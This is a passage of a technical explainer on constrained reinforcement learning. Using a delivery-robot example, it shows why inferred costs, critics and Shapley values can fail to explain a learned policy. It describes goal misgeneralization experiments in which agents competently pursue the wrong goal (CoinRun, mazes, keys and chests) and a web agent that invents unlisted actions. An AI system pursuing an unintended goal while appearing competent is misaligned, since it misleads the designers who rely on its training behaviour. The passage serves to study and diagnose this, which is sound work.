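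Costs that are equivalent in one environment can also differ in another. Suppose the designer uses the costs for k = 1 and later opens an entrance through which some deliveries start in Corridor. These deliveries would be assigned zero cost, although they pass the same people as before. Chirra and colleagues had more success with a milder change. They learned costs with one simulated robot and used them to train a four-legged robot on the same two tasks, only one of which used labels on whole runs. The four-legged robot was about as safe as robots trained on the true costs, but its average reward was somewhat lower.

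### Why cost advantages do not change

The cost advantage avoids the problem of choosing k. If a run continues from state s, the added terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes there. The new values are therefore

Q′_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) − Φ(s)

V′_C(s) = V_C(s) − Φ(s)

A′_C(s,a) = Q′_C(s,a) − V′_C(s) = A_C(s,a)

Under the robot's best policy, Q_C and V_C in Corridor both change from 1 to 1 − k, so the advantage there is still zero. At Start, going short still leads to a total cost of k + (1 − k) = 1, and the advantages are still +0.7 for going short and −0.3 for going long.

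The same reasoning applies to costs that depend on the run so far, like RCI's. When the agent is about to act, the costs already assigned are the same for all its options. If spreading the cost differently over the steps doesn't change a run's total, it can't change the expected difference in remaining cost between two options.

A designer can estimate the advantages without inferring per-step costs. If every delivery that went short was unsafe, compared with 30% of all deliveries, going short raised the probability of an unsafe run by 0.7. If the labels depend on a budget, she has to compare runs that had used similar amounts of it. That is harder when the costs are unknown, but a summary of the run like the one TraCeS learns could help.

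Advantages are therefore a sounder basis for attribution than inferred per-step costs, but they don't correct every error. For example, RLSF gives a short delivery a total of 2 instead of 1, which doubles the advantage of going short to 1.4. Advantages estimated from recorded runs can also reflect correlation rather than causation, so the driver who brakes for an unrecorded pedestrian would still appear to increase the risk.

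### Whether extra assumptions give a unique answer

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, claim that the total rewards of whole runs can identify the reward at each step under certain assumptions. They assume that each step's reward depends only on the current state, the current action and independent noise, that this rule stays the same over time, and that there are no hidden common causes. They also make two technical assumptions about the causal structure. Their method learns which parts of the state and action affect the reward at each step. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for teams of agents in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

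The robot example is a problem for this claim. For any k, we can assign a cost of k to going short and 1 − k to Corridor. Each of these cost functions depends only on the current state and action, stays the same over time, and involves no hidden cause. They all give the same totals, so these conditions aren't enough to determine which one is correct.

One of the technical assumptions, faithfulness, arguably rules out an environment this predictable, and randomness does help. Suppose the robot sometimes takes a wrong turn, so that a few deliveries meant to go short end up on Road and a few meant to go long end up in Corridor. If deliveries on Road cost nothing whichever way the robot meant to go, and those in Corridor always cost 1, the cost can't come from the decision to go short. The only remaining ambiguity is that a fixed amount could be added to the cost at Start and subtracted at the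 next step. If costs can't be negative, that amount must be zero, because subtracting it would make the cost at Road negative. In this case, the assumption that cost depends only on the current state and action helps locate the cost, because the wrong turns separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the place.

However, this argument works only if there are enough wrong turns, and Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the state and action normally determine what happens next. Their proof also uses a different argument. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and finds the weights by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty produces a unique answer even when the data don't determine one. For the original robot, with a separate weight for each state and action, it would minimise k² +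 (1 − k)², which gives k = 0.5 and so assigns half of the cost to a decision whose true immediate cost is zero.

Their training method also favours explanations in which few parts of the state and action affect the reward. In the robot example, it favours k = 0, where only the state matters, and k = 1, where only the action matters. The designer sets separate penalties for links from the state and links from the action, so these penalties could determine whether the method assigns the cost to the corridor or to the decision.

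Other assumptions narrow the range of k but can still give the wrong costs. If costs can't be negative, k must be between 0 and 1. If they also depend only on the state, k must be 0, which is right for this robot. But if the robot actually incurred the cost by turning into the corridor, the same assumptions would wrongly assign it to a state instead of that action.

More informative labels are a better solution when the designer can get them. A single delivery that begins in Corridor determines k, because its total cost is 1 − k. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments. They prove that, under a particular model of the evaluator's mistakes, comparisons between all possible parts of runs would determine the reward of every possible step. Shorter segments in RLSF help for the same reason, but they require more work from the evaluator. If each segment is one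 step long, she has to decide for herself which steps are unsafe.

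## Why cost attribution does not by itself explain a learned policy

Suppose a designer knows the true cost of every step and has calculated every cost advantage exactly. She can trace a violation to the decision that led to it, but she may still not know why the policy made it. The policy may be responding to something that has no effect on cost and so doesn't appear in her calculations.

### A robot that avoids red floors

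In a variation on the delivery robot example, the short route goes through a corridor in half of the deliveries and across an empty yard in the other half. Corridors cost 1, while yards and roads cost nothing. The rewards are still 10 for the short route and 6 for the road. The budget is 0, so the best policy takes the short route unless it goes through a corridor, in which case it takes the road. During training, every corridor has a red floor and every yard has a grey one.

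Two policies are optimal here, one that avoids corridors and one that avoids red floors. They take the same action in every training state, so they have identical visit counts, costs-to-go and cost advantages. Entering a corridor has a cost advantage of +1 under both policies.

Then someone paints the corridors grey. The first policy still takes the road, but the second now enters every corridor, and its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.5. If the designer analyses runs from after the change, she will correctly find that all of the cost arises in corridors and that taking the road would have avoided it. She won't find that the paint caused the change in route, because the cost of entering a corridor doesn't depend on the colour of its floor.

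A stricter budget or a different multiplier would not have prevented this, because neither policy incurs any cost in training. Which one a network learns depends on other things, such as whether it can detect a colour more easily than the shape of a corridor.

### Four things an explanation can be about

An explanation of the policy that avoids red floors could describe any of the following.

| Subject | Where the designer looks | What she finds |
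|---|---|---|
| The cost function | her own specification | corridors cost 1, whatever their colour |
| The policy's behaviour | its actions in many different states | it takes the road when the floor is red |
| The critic's predictions | the cost critic's estimates | entering a red corridor should cost about 1 |
| The computation inside the policy network | its weights and activations | how red pixels lead to the choice of the road |

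Visit shares and exact cost advantages measure the cost of the policy's behaviour under the designer's cost function. A learned critic only estimates this cost, with the errors described earlier. None of these quantities describes how the policy computes an action.

Many constrained algorithms are actor-critic methods, which separate the policy (the actor) from the estimates of future reward or cost (the critic). During training, the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust how likely the actor is to choose each action. After training, the actor chooses actions without using those estimates, so removing the critic would not change its behavior.

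Some systems do use such estimates when they act. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent next incurs a cost, and gives the policy this prediction as an extra input. The paper also describes earlier methods that block any action whose estimated chance of failure is too high. In either kind of system, changing the estimate can change the action. A designer would still have to check that it does, since a policy can ignore one of its inputs.

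Adding a filter can also mean that an explanation of the agent's estimates doesn't explain the action taken. *SafeRL-Lite*, a software library by Mishra, Vi and colleagues (2025), can replace an agent's unsafe actions and also calculates how much each input contributes to the agent's value estimates. In a test with a limit on the speed of a cart that balances a pole, the pole's angle contributed most, with an average score of 0.416, compared with 0.192 for the cart's velocity. But if the filter replaces an action because the cart is moving too fast, the scores don't explain the replacement, because they cover only the agent's estimates and not the filter.

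### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The red floor is an invented example, but trained agents have made the same kind of mistake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with this problem still acts competently in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward its designers used in training. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has a different problem, because it has lost its skill as well.

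They trained agents on simple video games whose levels varied widely, but kept one useful coincidence in each game. Then they removed the coincidence.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin was always at the right-hand end | the coin was in a random place | usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | the cheese was always in the upper right corner | the cheese was in a random place | went to the upper right corner |
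| Maze with a line | the goal was a yellow line | there was a red line and a yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | there were twice as many chests as keys | there were twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The reward was correct in every case. In CoinRun, the agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Running to the right earned the same points in training and was apparently easier to learn. In the last game, only chests brought a reward, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible worked well. When keys became plentiful, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

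Langosco and colleagues also tested how much variety in training would prevent the mistake. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In the maze, however, when they placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A few grey corridors in training might therefore be enough to correct the delivery robot, but a designer could not rely on that.

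One of their experiments compared the actor with the critic. They first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. They then replaced the wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. If the actor had pursued the states with the critic's highest estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

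The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though the critic's estimates had guided the actor's training. This is direct evidence against using a critic to explain a policy's behavior. A designer who relied on a map of the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

These agents learned from a reward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a cost or a budget, so the experiments don't show how often constrained training leads to the same mistake. Constraints can't rule the mistake out, because two policies that act identically in training have the same expected cost and reward. Constraints might make it less common in some tasks. For instance, if costs arose in corridors of many colours, a policy that avoided only red floors would exceed its budget during training, and the algorithm would correct it.

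### What behaviour reveals when a constraint is active

If the critic can't show which reward a policy is effectively optimising, a designer might try to infer it from the policy's behaviour. That reward may differ from the one she wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. As the previous section explained, potential shaping already makes several rewards fit equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an active constraint, one whose budget the policy uses in full, adds more ambiguity.

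Their clearest case involves a bonus for randomness, or entropy bonus, which many learning algorithms add to the reward. With this bonus, the best policy takes better actions more often but never gives an action zero probability. In the original robot example, let Δ be the reward for the short route minus the reward for the road. If the weight of the bonus is 1 and there is no budget, the best probability of going short is

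p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Each value of Δ leads to a different p, so an observer can calculate Δ from how often the robot goes short. With a budget of 0.3, p can't exceed 0.3, and the observer can no longer calculate Δ this way.

| Δ | p without a budget | p with a budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

An observer who sees the robot take the corridor 30% of the time can conclude only that Δ is at least −0.85, and can't tell which route brings more reward. If Δ is −0.5, the road brings more reward, but the bonus for randomness alone would make the robot take the corridor more often than the budget allows.

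The same thing happens in general. With one active constraint and an entropy bonus, the rewards that fit the behaviour are, apart from potential shaping,

(r − λc) + k·c, for any k ≥ 0

where r is the true reward and λ is the multiplier. Adding k·c makes costly actions more rewarding, but the multiplier rises to match and cancels the change. Each further active constraint adds its own term. Without the entropy bonus, there may be actions that the policy never takes, and their rewards could be lower by any amount without affecting the behaviour.

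This ambiguity matters when the budget changes. Suppose the true Δ is 4, and an observer who doesn't know about the budget sees p = 0.3. She infers that Δ is −0.85 and predicts that the robot will keep going short 30% of the time. But if the designer removes the budget and retrains the robot, it will go short 98% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. They gave each method the expert's exact visit frequencies, so any error came from the method, not from a shortage of data. The table shows the difference between the expert's visit frequencies and those of a policy trained on the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 to 2.

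| Method | Original limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the constraints, rewards only in the 20 edge cells | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Includes the constraints, rewards in any cell | almost 0 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the constraints, rewards in any cell | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The last method imitated the expert well but inferred a reward that was useful only under the original limits. The first method succeeded because it correctly assumed where rewards could occur, which ruled out the alternatives.

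The theorem assumes that the observed policy is optimal, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that practical policies are usually only approximately optimal. It also assumes that the observer knows which situations the policy can distinguish. A more basic difficulty is that the two robots in the red-floor example behave identically in training, so no method that uses only training runs can tell them apart, with or without an active constraint.

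### Which features the policy responds to

Some methods look for the features of a state that influence the policy, such as the colour of a floor. Shapley values, which earlier divided blame among the steps of a run, can divide a decision among features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that the result depends on what the designer divides. Their later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), distinguishes three targets:

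- behaviour, such as the probability of turning right
- outcomes, such as the total reward or cost that results
- predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes

Suppose a car reaches a junction where the left and right routes to its destination are equally long, and it turns right because a road sign points that way. The sign explains the turn but not the distance the car travels, which would have been the same on the left. The mileage on the sign doesn't influence this car, but an observer can use it to predict how far the car still has to go.

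The 2023 paper gives two examples in which explaining the value function leads to the wrong conclusion about behaviour. In a small grid, the best action is to go north from every square, so the agent would do equally well without knowing its position. But its vertical position helps predict how much reward is left, and in one of the lower squares that position has a Shapley value of −0.5. In a game of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, the agent has to block a line of two marks, so those marks determine its move. But the value function predicts a draw whatever the board looks like, so every square gets a Shapley value of zero.

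A cost critic has the same limitation. A third delivery robot might always take the road, whatever it observes. An accurate critic would still estimate that the short route costs 1 through a corridor and 0 across a yard. Shapley values for that estimate would give credit to the floor and the type of place, although neither affects what the robot does.

To explain behaviour rather than cost, the designer divides the probability that the robot takes the road between two features, colour and place. Suppose the robot is facing a red corridor. If neither feature is known, the probability is 0.5 under both of the original policies, because half of the deliveries involve a corridor. If both are known, it is 1. The Shapley values divide this increase of 0.5 between the two features, but the division depends on how the calculation fills in a feature it treats as unknown.

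| Policy | Unknown feature matches the known one, as in training: colour, place | Unknown feature varies independently: colour, place |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids corridors | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| Avoids red floors | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Always takes the road | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first version, knowing either feature reveals the other. Whichever feature comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Beechey and colleagues mostly use this version, and point out that it can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. The second version gives an unused feature zero credit, so it distinguishes the two robots.

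It can do this only because the calculation runs the policy on grey corridors and red yards, which never occurred in training. Including them is useful if the designer expects such places to exist. In other problems, varying the features independently could produce impossible situations, such as a car that is both parked and moving at full speed. The policy's response to those situations would explain little about its real behaviour.

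Explaining an outcome takes more work. Beechey and colleagues argue that an agent without access to a feature would probably act differently, so the designer has to work out how it would act and measure the resulting reward. To explain cost in the same way, she would have to hide the floor's colour from the robot and measure the cost of whole deliveries, because her critic's estimates are for a robot that can still see the colour.

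### Looking inside the network

Feature attribution identifies the inputs that influence an action, but not how the network uses them. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal computation directly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed example. It examines a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible.

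The network stores information in 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these channels hold planned paths. For example, a high number on a square in one of the "right" channels means a box on that square will move right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

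They tested this account by changing the channels. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels at each step caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved. Erasing the other 37 channels caused a 10.5% drop, whereas erasing a random 37 of the path channels caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. They also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. This worked in 88.1% of 10,000 cases with the channels for box and agent movements, and in about 99% with the channels that hold the next action.

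Earlier researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's plans from its activations. The probes could predict future moves, but they relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Edits based on the probe for the agent's own movements changed the agent's action in only 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the corresponding channels. Information can therefore predict an action without the network using it to choose that action.

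The study also shows that a correct account of costs can explain a policy poorly. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent generally prefers short paths because the network extends paths a few squares at a time, and the shorter one usually connects the box to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The numbers in the path channels don't reflect the length of a path, so the larger penalty for a longer path doesn't explain how the network chooses.

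The penalty probably explains why training favoured a network that finds short paths, but not how the network chooses one. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference between the reward and the learned values harmless. The mismatch is milder than the CoinRun agent's because the reward and the learned values usually lead to the same behaviour. Like the CoinRun agent, this agent learned from a single reward without a separate cost or budget.

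Sokoban is a favourable case. The board is a small grid, the network's channels have the same layout, and even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe several limits on what such methods can achieve:

- An analysis may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.
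- The work is slow and expensive for large networks, and most methods trace a single output instead of behaviour that unfolds over many steps.
- Knowing where a computation happens doesn't guarantee that someone can control it.
- Researchers developed most of the methods for transformers, the networks behind language models, and it is unclear how well they work on other designs.

The second limit is particularly relevant to CMDPs, because a budget violation often builds up over many steps. The fourth matters for robots whose policies use other kinds of network. Barez and colleagues still think mechanistic analysis is necessary for some purposes, such as confirming how a model produces a behaviour or giving guarantees beyond the tested situations. They call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

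In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that uses websites. They gave the agent, a small language model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Each invented action is a single step, so if it had a cost, the designer would know exactly where that cost arose. Finding out why the model invented the action was much harder, and the mechanistic explanation was incomplete.

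A probe could partly predict the error before the model began its answer. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked the invented one as more likely to be an error about 80% of the time. Shifting the model's activations along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the invented actions but also disrupted 7% of the valid ones. Much of this effect disappeared when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. When Aghzal and colleagues instead adjusted selected components of the network, their best setting corrected only 8.9% of the errors. They conclude that their explanation is only partial, even though one of their interventions usually works.

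### When costs and values are enough

For a small model that a designer has solved exactly, this extra work may be unnecessary. The policy solves an optimisation problem that contains only the rewards, costs, transitions and budget, so it cannot depend on hidden features. Values and multipliers can then explain it almost completely.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how close this connection can be. With an entropy bonus, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward r − λc. The probability of each action then follows from its value:

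π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/β)

Here Q subtracts the multiplier times the cost and adds any later bonuses for randomness, and β is the weight of the bonus. For the original robot with β = 1 and a budget of 0.3, the multiplier is about 4.85, so going short is worth 10 − 4.85 = 5.15 and going by road is worth 6. The formula then gives a probability of 0.3 for going short, whereas without the bonus both routes were worth 6 and their values couldn't explain why the robot went short three times in ten.

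The formula describes a solved model. A neural network that approximates the solution may match these probabilities in training but differ from them elsewhere, as the robot that avoids red floors does.

A designer may also have no need to explain the policy. If she reduces harm by moving people out of the corridor, the expected cost will fall by exactly the corridor's share, whatever made the robot go there. If a large share of the cost comes from a place where nothing bad happens, she has found a mistake in the cost function and can correct it without examining the network. These conclusions hold as long as the policy's behavior stays the same. A repair that changes what the robot sees, such as a new floor or a warning sign, could change what it does, and so could retraining on a corrected cost function.

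### Testing an explanation by intervention

The designer can derive and test predictions from the claim that a robot avoids corridors because they are costly. The table applies to the red-floor example unless otherwise noted.

| Intervention | Prediction if the explanation is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the appearance but not the cost, by painting a corridor grey | the robot still takes the road | it enters the corridor |
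| Give a harmless place the same appearance, by painting a yard red | the robot still crosses the yard | it takes the road |
| Change the budget and retrain, for example from 0.3 to 0.5 in the original example | the robot goes short half the time instead of 30% | its behaviour stays the same or changes in another way |
| Change a safety estimate while the robot is acting, if the explanation says that the robot uses it | the robot's choices change accordingly | they stay the same |
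| Edit the activations that supposedly represent a corridor | the robot acts as if the corridor had appeared or disappeared | nothing changes, or random edits have the same effect |

The first two tests distinguish a policy that avoids corridors from one that avoids red floors, and the designer can run them on a finished policy in a simulator. Retraining instead shows whether the cost and budget influenced what the policy learned. MacGlashan and colleagues did this kind of test when they reduced the early penalty for falling and their two-legged robot began to make progress. But if all the corridors still have red floors, retraining can't show whether the new policy responds to a corridor's shape or its colour.

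Each test also needs a comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues erased equal numbers of channels from two groups, and Aghzal and colleagues counted the valid actions that their correction disrupted. Langosco and colleagues separated two explanations that fitted the earlier results equally well, "go right" and "go to the wall", by using the wall that the agent could pass through. Repeating a test under slightly different conditions is also important, because a small change in the prompt weakened the correction for the web agent.

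The hardest part may be thinking of the right feature to test. A designer who doesn't suspect that the floor's colour affects the policy won't repaint the floor to check. She can rely less on guesswork by randomly varying the colours, lighting, layout and objects in the simulator and looking for changes in behaviour that the costs don't explain, but this can reveal only features that the simulator can vary.
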